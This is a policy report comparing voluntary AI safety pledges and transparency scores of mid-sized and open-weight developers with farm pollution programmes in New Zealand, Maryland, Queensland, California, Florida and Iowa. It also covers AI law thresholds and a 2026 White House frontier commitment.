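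Mistral and Z.ai had two years to write the framework they had promised, but hadn't published one. Cost is not a convincing excuse for a company as valuable as Mistral, though it might be for a five-person lab that signed the same text. Alibaba and DeepSeek hadn't published a framework either, but they had never signed the pledge. Counting only broken pledges therefore makes companies that never signed look better than those that at least accepted the goal.

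The European Union's code of practice gives companies a stronger reason to sign, because they can use it to show that they comply with EU law. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists which of 13 developers had signed by December 2025. Seven had signed in full, including Mistral and Writer, an American startup that sells AI to large companies. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. The five that had not signed were Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, the image company Midjourney and AI21 Labs, an Israeli startup that releases open-weight models.

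Outsiders can't easily tell whether Mistral and Writer do what the code asks, because the law behind it requires developers to publish little. What companies publish for other reasons suggests that signing the code is a poor guide to how open they are. AI21 Labs is among the most open companies in the index although it didn't sign, and Mistral, which did, is among the most secretive.

Canada's 2023 voluntary code covers organisations that manage generative AI systems as well as those that develop them, according to Wang and colleagues. A startup with a product built on another company's model could therefore sign the code and have commitments to carry out. It would have less to carry out under a promise about the severe risks of frontier models.

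### How mid-sized and open-weight developers score

The Transparency Index scores companies out of 100, with one point for each item of information they disclose, from the sources of their training data to their rules on misuse. The average score in 2025 was 41. IBM came first with 95, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. Writer disclosed that its model cost about $7 million to $8 million to build, so a company doesn't need a frontier lab's budget to document its work in detail.

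According to Wan and colleagues, smaller companies tend to be more willing to explain how they built a model, while frontier labs put more of their resources into written policies. This partly contradicts the prediction that large developers will do more of everything. Small companies may be more open because they have less to lose from revealing their methods and few other ways to win the trust of cautious customers.

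Mistral was in the bottom three, with Midjourney and xAI. Its score fell by 37 points in a year, or more than two-thirds, and it got none of the 34 points for information on data, computing and the other inputs to its model. The 2025 edition was harder than the one before, since only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same. Mistral also didn't write a report for the researchers, who had to search for the information themselves. These changes don't explain the whole drop, because Anthropic faced the same new questions, didn't write a report either and lost only five points.

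Some companies may disclose so much because of who their customers are. According to Stanford CRFM's project page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored around five times as many points for information on inputs as the other nine. A bank that builds on a model takes on some of its risks and can demand answers that an individual user is unlikely to ask for. This fits the interviews in which developers said they took more care because of their clients.

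However, all four business suppliers wrote their own reports for the index, while only three of the other nine companies did. Companies could also correct their scores in discussion with the researchers, and AI21 Labs gained 19 points that way. Some of the apparent effect of having business customers may therefore come from taking part in the scoring. The pattern also depends on only three companies, because Amazon, the fourth supplier, scored 39, about the same as Google.

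Several developers refused to take part, including Cohere and the Chinese startup 01.AI, while Stability AI and Z.ai didn't reply. One company said its staff were too busy to prepare a report, which matches the staff shortages developers describe in surveys. Another said this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

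Information about safety testing is scarcer than the overall scores suggest. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their model could do, but only four tested it for risks before release and published the results when they released it. Of the five companies whose main model was open-weight, AI21 Labs and IBM did this, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta did not. Only IBM published enough for an outsider to repeat its risk tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that good ability scores help to sell a model, while a frank account of its risks could help someone sue the developer.

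The Safety Index is more a judgement of quality. Seven outside experts used 37 indicators to grade nine companies from A to F in six areas. The table combines these grades with each company's Transparency Index points for information about risks.

| Developer | Signed the EU code | Points for risk information, 2025 (out of 5) | Safety grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | No | 3 | Not graded |
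| Writer | Yes | 2 | Not graded |
| DeepSeek | No | 1 | F |
| Alibaba | No | 0 | D- |
| Mistral | Yes | 0 | F |
| Z.ai | No | Not scored | D- |

Mistral had the lowest score of the nine companies. xAI also failed, despite having far more computing power than Mistral.

The highest grade was Anthropic's C+, so the standard was demanding. The experts applied it regardless of company size, though some indicators, such as a strategy for existential risk or a published whistleblowing policy, would make little sense for a lab of five people. The reviewers also gave Mistral and Z.ai little credit for signing the Seoul commitments, since neither had produced a framework. The Future of Life Institute believes that the Chinese companies' grades largely reflect China's regulations, so a D- for Alibaba or Z.ai does not reliably measure what either does voluntarily.

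The grades depend heavily on what companies disclose. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute acknowledges that it can't easily tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. Not answering is some evidence of poor practices, since a company with good results would usually want to show them, but it is weaker evidence than a failed inspection.

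Neither index covers small open-weight labs such as Arcee or the individuals who publish most of the models on Hugging Face. One reason is the work involved. The 2025 Transparency Index took its team a year. AI agents could reduce that work enough to make wider coverage practical. For the six companies that didn't write a report, Wan and colleagues had an agent search for the same information as their own researchers. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 of the 100 questions for each company, and missed information they had found on eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so an expert still had to check its findings.

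Even a perfect search can find only what a developer has published. The Safety Index covers evidence up to June 3, 2026, and outsiders tested Mistral's Large 4 four months later. The index is meant to reward that kind of testing, but its experts can credit Mistral for it only if the company publishes what the testers did and found.

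## Farm programmes that stayed voluntary and those replaced by rules

When a voluntary pledge is only partly kept, a government can leave it alone, press harder for compliance or pass a rule. Five of the six farm programmes below ended with binding rules of some kind, while Iowa's has stayed voluntary since 2013.

### Fencing cows out of New Zealand's streams

Cows that wade into a stream foul the water and break down its banks. In 2001, New Zealand television news showed cows doing this while the country was advertising itself to tourists as pure and unspoilt. A campaign against "dirty dairying" followed.

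In May 2003 Fonterra, the farmer-owned co-operative that bought most of New Zealand's milk, signed the *Dairying and Clean Streams Accord* (Ministry of Agriculture and Forestry, 2003) with ministers and regional councils. The accord was not legally binding. Its main target was to keep dairy cattle out of 50% of streams, rivers and lakes by 2007 and 90% by 2012. A stream counted if it flowed all year, was wider than a stride and was more than ankle-deep.

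To measure progress, Fonterra had an assessor ask farmers each year how many kilometres of such water they had and how much of it cattle could reach, according to Botha, an expert witness in a 2012 court case over regional farming rules. A farm passed only if cattle could reach none of it. In the 2010–11 season, 84% of farms passed. The agriculture ministry then inspected 587 farms and found that only 42% passed.

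Botha may have been too harsh in calling the farmers who overstated their progress free riders who enjoyed cleaner rivers at their neighbours' expense. The same inspections found that 78% of the total length of streams was closed to cattle, according to the partners' statement in Scoop's *Improving fresh water quality is the common goal* (2011). That left farmers 12 percentage points short of the target, which was also measured by length, with a year to go. The average farm needed only another 800 metres of fence, according to Forest & Bird's *Accord laggards letting down water quality work*. A farmer who forgot one short stretch, or thought it too small to count, would have wrongly reported a pass. Mistakes like these nearly always make a farm look better than it is, so the gap between the farmers' reports and the inspections doesn't prove that most of these farmers lied.

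Within weeks, Fonterra told its suppliers that they had to finish their fences by June 2013, and it put the requirement into their contracts. From 2013 a second voluntary agreement covered most dairy companies. The companies reported that farmers had closed 98.3% of the length of these waterways to cattle by May 2018, according to *Sustainable Dairying*, a report from the dairy farmers' industry body, DairyNZ. Outside auditors had checked this measure in earlier years but didn't check the 2018 figure, which also leaves out the Taranaki region.

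The national rule, the Ministry for the Environment's *Stock exclusion regulations*, came last. It took effect in September 2020 but did not bind existing dairy farms until July 2023, when the fencing was almost complete. Fonterra's contracts probably did more than the law to get dairy farmers to fence their streams. The government has since relaxed the rules for less intensively grazed beef cattle and deer, but not for dairy cattle.

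Farmers did not always comply with legally binding rules either. The 2003 agreement also covered dairy effluent, which regional rules already governed. In 2010–11 only 69% of farms fully complied with those rules, whereas 99% of regular stock crossings had the bridges or culverts called for in the agreement. A bridge probably makes it easier to move the herd, so the farmer benefits too. Botha gives a more striking example of how fast farmers adopt profitable changes. Imports of palm kernel, a cheap cattle feed, rose from under 5,000 tonnes to 1.4 million tonnes in ten years.

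### Maryland after the fish kills

Maryland set up a voluntary programme in 1989 to encourage farmers to follow nutrient management plans, which specify how much fertiliser and manure to put on each field and when. By early 1998, approved plans covered about 900,000 of the state's 1.7 million acres of cropland, or 53%, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal Note, House Bill 300*. That is a respectable share for a voluntary programme, although a farmer can have a plan without following it.

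In 1997 large numbers of fish died in rivers on Maryland's Eastern Shore, and people who worked on the water reported memory loss. Scientists suspected *Pfiesteria*, a microscopic organism, and a commission appointed by the governor investigated whether the chicken manure that farmers spread on nearby fields was causing the outbreak. The commission recommended replacing the voluntary programme, and the legislature passed a law within months.

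Later research cast doubt on the science behind the alarm. Chesapeake Quarterly's *Pfiesteria on the Brain* (2007) describes a four-year study of commercial fishers on the bay that found no new cases of illness. The doctor who led the research still believed that something had harmed people in 1997, but said "I have no idea" about the link to *Pfiesteria*. The case for controlling manure didn't depend on that link, because nutrients had been polluting the Chesapeake Bay for decades, but it took the *Pfiesteria* scare, which may have been mistaken, to get a law passed.

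Maryland's 1998 law applied to nearly every farm. Anyone with more than $2,500 in gross farm income, or more than about 8,000 pounds of livestock, had to have a plan and carry it out (Pease 1998, *The Maryland Water Quality Improvement Act of 1998*). The state offered up to $3 an acre towards the cost. Farmers could be fined up to $250 for not having a plan and up to $2,000 a year for ignoring one.

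For *Regulating Farmers*, Perez (2011) interviewed 60 farmers in Maryland and two neighbouring states that also introduced rules. Only 30% of Maryland's farmers had a plan by the first deadline in 2001. Many were angry at being blamed for the fish kills, and the state had too few certified people to write the plans. After years of warning letters and small fines, almost all of them had a plan by 2008.

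Getting farmers to follow the plans was harder. About 65% of the farms Maryland inspected complied, and most of the rest had let their plans go out of date. Several farmers told Perez they kept "double books", one plan for inspectors and another for themselves. Others claimed higher expected yields than they usually got, which allowed them to use more fertiliser.

Results have improved only slightly since then. In fiscal 2025, 98% of farmers filed the yearly report, and 76% of the 1,008 farms reviewed passed at the first attempt, according to the Maryland Department of Agriculture's *Harvesting Success*. In an earlier report from the department (2024), 22% of the farms inspected failed because their plan was missing, expired or incomplete, and only 1% because they had used too much fertiliser or manure. Overuse is much harder to spot than an expired plan, so its true rate could be considerably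 higher.

A simpler provision of the same law required the companies that supply chicken feed, such as Tyson and Perdue, to add an enzyme that reduces the phosphorus in manure. Perez recommends more measures like this one, which changed the manure on many farms without any decision by the farmers.

### The Great Barrier Reef

Fertiliser and soil from farms in Queensland wash down rivers to the Great Barrier Reef. The state's first reef protection rules took effect on January 1, 2010, according to Waschka (2012). A new state government elected in 2012 put them under review. Green Career's *New sugar system gives Reef command to farmers* reports that the government then announced it would roll back regulation of sugar cane, and launched a voluntary programme, Smartcane BMP, with A$3.5 million. Under Smartcane, growers learn better methods and can have their farms accredited.

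After another change of government, the new minister was disappointed with the uptake and sent compliance officers to cane farms. The Queensland Farmers' Federation thought the criticism unfair because growers had got 25% of the state's cane area accredited in under four years, which it said was on schedule. The two sides were using different standards, since a programme can meet its contract milestones and still be too slow to protect the reef.

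In 2019 the state passed stricter rules. Cane growers have to keep records, meet minimum standards and draw up a nitrogen and phosphorus budget for the farm. The rules also cover cattle, banana and grain producers, most of them for the first time. AgForce, a farm lobby group, calls the record-keeping onerous and wants voluntary guidelines with incentives instead.

Queensland Government's *Statutory reviews* reports that a 2024 government review found the rules had changed what farmers do and that voluntary programmes had helped the rules work. The review came from the state's own environment department, so it is weak evidence of success. Smartcane has survived as a way of showing compliance. As of May 2026, accredited farms were a lower priority for inspection, according to a Queensland Government (2026) factsheet.

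### Leafy greens and the small grower

American produce growers had voluntary federal guidance on food safety from 1998, but nobody kept a good count of how many followed it. In September 2006, spinach contaminated with *E. coli* made 204 people ill and killed three, according to Perishable News' *The California Leafy Greens Industry Provides An Example* (2017). Federal officials told people to stop eating fresh spinach until they found the source, so sales collapsed for all growers, however careful they had been. Scientists eventually traced the outbreak to a single farm in California.

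The industry wrote its own rules within months. The California Leafy Greens Marketing Agreement, which began in 2007, is voluntary for handlers, the companies that pack and ship the greens. A handler that joins must make sure its greens come from fields that meet minimum standards, which left growers with less choice than "voluntary" suggests. Soon nearly all greens farmers in California and Arizona had pledged to follow similar standards, according to the Cornucopia Institute, which campaigns for small farms.

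Market concentration made this easier. Two companies sold about 90% of the bagged salad in American shops, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Outbreak Linked to Spinach Forces Reassessment of Food Safety Practices*. They had a lot to lose from another farm's mistake and could spread the cost of record-keeping over large sales.

Many small growers, by contrast, strongly resisted the national version that the industry proposed in 2009, as Food Safety News' *Marketing Food Safety* (2012) reports. Some suspected that large companies wanted to raise their smaller competitors' costs. A University of California survey of growers' costs also concluded that a single standard for everyone was not appropriate, according to Growing Produce's *Leafy Greens Food Safety Price Jumps*.

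Congress required federal rules in 2011, and the Food and Drug Administration completed its produce rule in late 2015. The rule exempts farms that sell no more than $25,000 of produce a year. Farms with less than $500,000 in total food sales get a partial exemption if they sell mostly to consumers, or to shops and restaurants nearby. These thresholds rise with inflation. Larger farms had to comply first, and the smallest covered farms got two more years.

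A size threshold makes sense when much of the cost of complying is fixed. If training, water tests and records cost $5,000 a year, they take up 10% of revenue for a farm with $50,000 in sales but only 0.1% for a farm with $5 million. Government economists later estimated that the actual rule would cost the smallest fully covered farms nearly 7% of their sales, and the largest well under 1%.

The partial exemption depends on a farm's customers as well as its size, which is sensible because a small farm can do widespread harm if its spinach is bagged and sold across the country. Lawmakers who exempt AI developers based only on revenue or computing power overlook that a tiny company's model can reach millions of users.

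The rules have not ended outbreaks. In 2018, romaine lettuce from the area around Yuma, Arizona, made 210 people ill and killed five, although Arizona had its own version of the industry agreement. There might have been more outbreaks without the agreements and the federal rule, but such outbreaks are too rare to tell.

### A required result in the Everglades

Florida gave farmers a phosphorus target and left the methods largely to them. Phosphorus from the sugar-cane fields south of Lake Okeechobee was damaging the Everglades, a marsh whose native plants need very little of it. The change came from a lawsuit, not from the poor results of a voluntary scheme. The lawsuit was settled in 1991, and a court made the settlement binding the following year (Qiu and Ciuca, 2026, *Settlement Agreement Report*).

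A 1994 state law required the farming area to release at least 25% less phosphorus than it would have under the practices of 1979 to 1988. Every grower must take part but can choose from a list of practices, such as placing fertiliser more precisely, holding water on the fields longer and keeping sediment out of the drains. Officials measure the phosphorus where water leaves the area.

The area has cut phosphorus by an average of 57% since 1996 (Florida Politics, *South Florida farmers again beat benchmark*), and by 65% in the year to April 2026 (Florida Farm Bureau, *EAA Farmers Exceed Phosphorus Reduction Goals*, 2026). Either the practices worked much better than lawmakers had expected or the target was too easy. The second is at least partly true, because the marsh still gets too much phosphorus. The state also had to build large wetlands to clean the water further, and Inside Climate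 News' *Pollution Persists in the Florida Everglades Despite 40-Year Restoration Effort, Report Says* reports that none of them fully met the phosphorus standard.

A rule like this requires something officials can measure. They can test the water in a canal, but no similar test yet exists for the harm an AI company causes.

### Iowa's voluntary strategy

Nitrogen and phosphorus from Iowa's farms flow down the Mississippi to the Gulf of Mexico, where they help create a large area with too little oxygen for most sea life. In 2013 the state adopted a plan to cut its losses of both nutrients by 45%. For farms, the plan relies on farmers voluntarily adopting conservation practices, according to Iowa State University's *The Iowa Nutrient Reduction Strategy*.

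KJAN's *Reviews are mixed as the Iowa plan to cut nutrient runoff* reports that after ten years, Iowa farmers had planted cover crops on almost three million acres, about a quarter of what the plan recommends. At that pace, reaching the recommended acreage would take about 40 years in all. This estimate assumes that farmers keep planting cover crops, but many growers in Indiana stopped.

Fertiliser use rose instead of falling. When the state wrote the plan, farmers who alternated corn with another crop were putting about 150 pounds of nitrogen on each acre of corn, though their profits would have peaked at 133. The average later rose to 173 pounds, even though using less would have saved them money. That was enough to raise nitrate in the water draining from those fields by an estimated 18%, according to *If the Iowa Nutrient Reduction Strategy had a United Way style progress*, an article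 by the local conservation group Prairie Rivers of Iowa. Farmers may see the extra nitrogen as insurance against a poor harvest. Many of the farmers Perez interviewed around the Chesapeake also preferred to fertilise for the largest possible crop rather than the usual one.

The plan's defenders say it needs more time. Iowa's agriculture secretary, Mike Naig, says the work will take several decades and that more partners are joining in. State geologist Keith Schilling told The Gazette that changing practices on about 27 million acres of cropland was always going to be slow. The state revised the plan in 2025, replaced its yearly report with an online dashboard and put $3 million into a trial of planted strips along streams above Des Moines and Cedar Rapids. Officials also cite record public funding and growing investment by farmers.

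Critics reply that the money has achieved little. Federal conservation programmes alone gave Iowa more than $467 million in 2021. Alicia Vasto of the Iowa Environmental Council told KJAN that the scale of change was small. Her colleague Fowle (March 2026) complained in *Iowa's Water Quality Transparency Problem* that the state was not open enough about its progress, while nitrate was contributing to restrictions on water use.

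The defenders are right that rivers respond slowly and that a wet year can hide real improvements, but neither point explains why farmers are using more fertiliser. Maryland's experience suggests that a law would not fix this quickly, since Iowa's inspectors would have just as much trouble checking how much fertiliser farmers use as Maryland's did.

### Four possible triggers

Four things might explain why governments or companies replace a voluntary programme with rules: a visible disaster, independent measurement, a source that investigators can trace, and large buyers who want the same standard for everyone.

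| Case | Result of the voluntary stage | Disaster | Independent measurement | Traceable source | Large buyers in favour | What replaced or joined it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand dairy | 78% of stream length closed to cattle | No | Yes, on farms | Partly | Yes | Supply contracts by 2013, national rules in 2020 |
| Maryland | Plans for 53% of cropland | Yes | Little | No | No | State law in 1998 |
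| Great Barrier Reef | 25% of cane area accredited | No single event | Little | No | No | Rules in 2010, a partial retreat, stricter rules in 2019 |
| Leafy greens | Unknown | Yes | Little | Yes | Yes | Industry agreement in 2007, federal rule in 2015 |
| Everglades | Little or no voluntary stage | No | Yes, in canals | Partly | No | Required 25% cut from 1994 |
| Iowa | About a quarter of the cover crops needed | No single event | Yes, in rivers | No | No | Nothing so far |

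Disasters seem mainly to affect when rules are adopted. Maryland passed its law less than a year after the fish kills, and the leafy greens industry had its agreement by the spring after the outbreak. But the other three programmes got rules without a disaster. A disaster can also direct attention to the wrong cause, as the *Pfiesteria* episode may have done.

Measurement had the clearest effect in New Zealand, where Fonterra changed its policy the same month the ministry published its inspection results. In Iowa, years of nitrate readings have led to no rule. The New Zealand inspectors checked individual farms against a specific promise, while a reading from an Iowa river reflects runoff from thousands of farms and changes with the rain. If this difference explains the outcomes, general statistics on AI incidents will put less pressure on small developers than tests of whether their models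 behave as described in their model cards.

Maryland and Queensland introduced rules without traceability, but traceability affects how well a rule works. Florida can measure what leaves the farming area, so growers can choose their own methods. Inspectors can also check practices they can see, such as fences or the roll bars that Sweden required on tractors. Where they can see neither the harm nor the practice, they check paperwork, and some farmers will keep a separate set of records for inspectors.

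Large buyers acted faster than governments. New Zealand's national rules came almost nine years after the inspections, and the federal produce rule came nine years after the spinach outbreak. But size alone doesn't make a buyer want rules. Maryland had to impose the feed requirement on the large chicken companies around the Chesapeake. Fonterra and the salad companies had more reason to act because the reputation of their products depended on every supplier. Hugging Face has a similar reach among open-weight developers, but it loses much less when one of their models causes harm.

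### The trouble with picking famous cases

These six cases can't show how often any trigger leads to rules. Five were included because rules followed, and people write more about programmes that end in a political fight. Many voluntary farm programmes have continued for decades with little attention, including most American cost-share programmes.

Suppose there are 100 voluntary programmes and governments eventually replace eight with rules. A researcher studies those eight and finds that four had a disaster. Either of the following could be true:

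| | Programmes with a disaster | Share replaced by rules | Programmes without a disaster | Share replaced by rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disasters are rare | 20 | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Disasters are common | 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) | 50 | 4 of 50 (8%) |

In the first row, a disaster makes a rule four times as likely, while in the second it has no effect. The eight cases look the same in both rows, so a researcher can tell the rows apart only by counting the disasters that were not followed by a rule.

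The same bias probably makes voluntary programmes look worse than they are, because governments are more likely to replace the ones that disappoint them. Iowa is only one comparison, and it differs from the others in many ways. Much of the damage from its runoff falls on people in other states, who can't vote in Iowa. That may explain Iowa's lack of rules better than any of the four triggers.

### Whether the threat of rules works in advance

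New Zealand's farmers knew from the start that the alternative to the voluntary agreement was tougher regulation. Dann (2003), in *Back Fonterra, farmers are warned*, reports that agriculture minister Jim Sutton told them to support the agreement or face rules that would probably cost them more. Botha also argues that voluntary schemes work best when they are backed by law. Farmers did fence most of their streams, but there was no similar group of farmers who faced no threat of regulation, so it is hard to tell how much the threat contributed. Some would have put up fences anyway to control their herds.

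A threat to regulate everyone also gives a single farmer little reason to act. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 farms face a rule that would cost each of them $20,000. If they all fence their streams voluntarily, the chance of the rule falls by 50 percentage points, worth $10,000 to each farm. But one farm's fence lowers the chance by only 0.005 points, worth $1 to its owner. A co-operative that buys from nearly all of them can consider the benefit to the whole group, so Fonterra is more likely than any one of its suppliers to act on a threat like Sutton's.

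Delaware offers better evidence about individual farmers. It passed its own nutrient law after the fish kills, but let a commission made up mostly of farmers write the regulations and phased them in slowly. According to Perez, only 20% of farmers needed a plan by the first deadline in 2003, yet plans already covered more than 40% of the eligible land, so many farmers had probably acted before they had to. Large farms may account for some of the gap, since one big farm can cover as much land as many small ones. The state also helped pay for the plans, and the law had already passed, which made the requirement more credible than a minister's warning.

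Delaware's early enthusiasm didn't last. By the fifth and final year of the phase-in, it had plans for only 70% of the land that required them, and its commission had issued a handful of fines. Maryland started badly but kept sending letters and fines, and reached almost all its farmers. Friendly rules may bring volunteers in early, but regulators still have to pursue the farmers who don't volunteer.

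A rival bill in Maryland in 1998 would have tested whether a conditional threat of regulation could get farmers to adopt the practices voluntarily. Farmers would have had until July 2000 to bring 75% of the farmland in each critical watershed under approved management. If they missed the target, the practices would have become compulsory from 2001, starting with farms that used manure. If they met it, they would have had two more years to bring in the remaining land. The legislature passed the other law, so it is unknown whether farmers would have met the target.

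Queensland's approach avoids the problem of the $1 incentive, because a cane grower who gets accredited becomes a lower priority for inspection whatever the neighbours do. A regulator could similarly offer fewer checks to small AI developers that submit to an outside test, but this would work only for developers that otherwise expect to be checked.

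## AI safety law and the developers below its thresholds

Few smaller AI developers expect a safety inspection. The best-known AI safety laws in the United States and Europe concentrate on the most capable models, which a handful of companies train. Some laws do apply to smaller developers, mostly because of what their products do. Texas also gives them a legal advantage for following a voluntary standard.

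### Laws for the most capable models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires developers to publish whether and how far they follow national and international standards and accepted industry best practices. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach, according to Fryc. These provisions require developers to explain their approach to outside standards, but not to run any particular test. A developer that admitted to following few standards might still comply with the law, though it would have to defend that choice to customers and, after an accident, perhaps to a court.

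The European Union's AI Act uses computing power to identify the models that need the most scrutiny. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act presumes a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations. Each operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as a multiplication. The Act treats such a model as posing a systemic risk and places extra duties on its developer.

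A developer can estimate its position with a common rule of thumb:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training data. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, a little under two-thirds of the threshold. The same model would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion tokens. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only the parameters in use count.

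A fixed compute threshold covers fewer dangerous models as training becomes more efficient. Suppose a model with a certain dangerous ability takes 4 × 10^25 operations to train today, and better methods halve that figure every year. In two years a developer could train an equally dangerous model with 10^25 operations, without going over the threshold.

The European Commission can respond to this by designating a model that falls below the threshold. The Act lists factors for it to consider, including the number of parameters, the training data, test results, how autonomously the model can act and how many people use it. The Act presumes that a model has a large effect on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. This resembles the American rule for fruit and vegetable farms, which takes account of a farm's customers as well as its sales. But a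 lab that gives its weights away may not know how many businesses use them, and Kierans and colleagues find it unclear what else would lead the Commission to designate a model.

### Laws about what a product does

A five-person startup's product can fall into another of the AI Act's categories, high-risk systems, even if the startup hasn't trained a model. The Act defines these systems mainly by their intended uses and predictable misuses, in areas such as employment, education, essential services and border control. Kierans and colleagues give the example of a system that evaluates job candidates, which would be high-risk because of the decisions it affects, whatever the size of the company that sells it.

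Some American states also regulate AI according to how it is used. Montana requires organisations that deploy AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk management framework that takes outside standards into account. Colorado's original AI Act required deployers to run a risk management programme in line with a recognised framework, and gave them a legal defence if they did. A state working group later proposed removing the references to outside standards, so startups can't assume that a framework will keep its legal status.

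Fryc describes bills in Illinois, Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that would require both chatbot providers and frontier developers to have a public safety plan and a separate plan for protecting children. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislatures have concentrated on chatbots and automated decisions. A startup that sells a companion app or a hiring tool is therefore more likely to face a new state law than a lab that only publishes model weights, even though the lab can't withdraw its model if something goes wrong.

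### How the Texas defence works

Texas's AI law makes following a safety framework optional, but gives an affirmative defence to developers and deployers that comply with the risk framework from NIST, the US standards agency, or another recognised one. This defence can defeat a claim even if the accusation is true, though the accused company normally has to prove the facts that support it.

Several proposals would give voluntary standards more weight. A bill in Washington state would presume that a company complies with the law if it follows NIST's framework or ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI. A New York bill would go further and require companies to have a policy that conforms to NIST's framework or another standard that the state's attorney general names.

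Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont would protect developers from product liability lawsuits if they follow industry best practice in testing and auditing their systems. Developers would also have to send the attorney general a data sheet on the system's intended uses, its training data, the risks they foresaw and the results of attempts to make the system misbehave. Because developers would need evidence of testing, these requirements are harder to satisfy with a policy document alone. Deployers would need only a risk management framework that incorporates outside standards.

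Courts can already treat voluntary standards as evidence of reasonable care, but following industry custom is not always enough. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found that a tugboat operator breached its duty of care by not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats had none. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the cargo lost without one.

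A court that reasoned this way could find the invented 12-employee company from earlier negligent, even if none of its competitors tested their models. Its test would have cost $100,000 and prevented an expected $300,000 of harm, most of it to other people. The company left the harm to other people out of its own calculation, but the court would include it. The threat of a lawsuit works only if the victims can trace the harm to the company, afford to sue and collect the money.

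### Three invented developers

Suppose three companies sell their products in the European Union and in every American state mentioned so far.

Ash has 300 employees and has trained a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Birch has 12 employees and has trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. It lets anyone download the model. Cedar has five employees and uses another company's model to rank job applicants.

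| | Ash | Birch | Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | 1.8 × 10^25 | 4.8 × 10^23 | None |
| EU systemic-risk category | Yes, by presumption | Only if the Commission designates its model | No, since it makes no model |
| EU high-risk category | Depends on how it sells the model | Depends on how it sells the model | Yes |
| California and New York frontier laws | Unlikely, since its model is behind the frontier | No | No |
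| Texas defence | Available | Available | Available |
| White House commitment of 2026 | Not a signer | Not a signer | Not a signer |

Cedar, the smallest of the three, has a clear reason to hire a lawyer. Birch used about 5% of the EU's compute threshold and sells nothing for a specific sensitive purpose, so it falls outside the systemic-risk and high-risk categories. Its customers may use its model in ways that bring them under the law, but by then Birch no longer controls the copies.

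The legal protection in the Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills would also be worth more to Ash than to Birch. Suppose the required testing and paperwork cost $60,000 a year, and each company has a 2% yearly chance of being liable for $30 million of harm. Ash could pay the full amount, so the protection is worth $600,000 a year to it. Birch owns only $400,000 and can't pay more than that, so the protection is worth at most 2% × $400,000 = $8,000 a year to it.

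Lawyers call a company in Birch's position judgment-proof. Its founders might still want the protection, because a lawsuit could destroy a company they expect to be worth far more later. A large customer could also insist on it. Without such reasons, legal protection is a weak incentive for the smallest developers.

Kierans and colleagues argue that AI companies should also be liable for harm from misuse of their systems, much as the operator of a nuclear plant remains liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate. This would give an open-weight lab a strong reason to test what users could do with its model before releasing it. They also suggest copying the American cap on nuclear liability, which could encourage companies to adopt strict standards in return. But a cap would matter little to Birch unless it were below $400,000.

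### The White House commitment

Congress has not passed a general law on AI safety. President Trump opposes one, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was "elusive" and that technical progress had made the House task force's earlier proposals obsolete, Duball reports. Instead, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities on September 29, 2026.

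The signers agreed that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely. However, their specific promises concern companies that train and deploy frontier models, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines they accepted in December. The last column of this table is about whether a five-person lab could make the same promises.

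| Promise | Deadline | Could a five-person lab do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Plan by December 31, 2026, minimum standards by January 31, 2027 | Partly, with free tests and filters |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work | December 31, 2026 | Hardly, because the same people would build and check them |
| An outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026 | Only if the audit were cheap or someone else paid |
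| Review by an independent committee of the board | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 | Unlikely, because few tiny companies have independent directors |

The auditors have no deadline, and the White House announced no way of enforcing the promises, which Trump called "morally binding". A federal order from June 2026 is also voluntary. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the order invites companies to give national security agencies early access to the models that are best at hacking, but gives the government no power to block a release. Neither initiative covers Birch or Cedar.

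That could change if the promises became law. The accord includes the line "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). If lawmakers copied the text without adding a size threshold, a five-person lab would need an audit, a separate safety team and an independent board committee. Lawmakers would do better to start from what such a lab can do, which is mostly to run standard tests and publish the results.

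Many founders and investors are happy with the voluntary approach. At an industry event in San Francisco in October, speakers said that light government regulation would bring higher profits for companies that build AI for defence and security, according to ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry* (2026). This commercial argument doesn't show that self-policing works. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, judges the accord more on its merits, calling it in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions unanswered.

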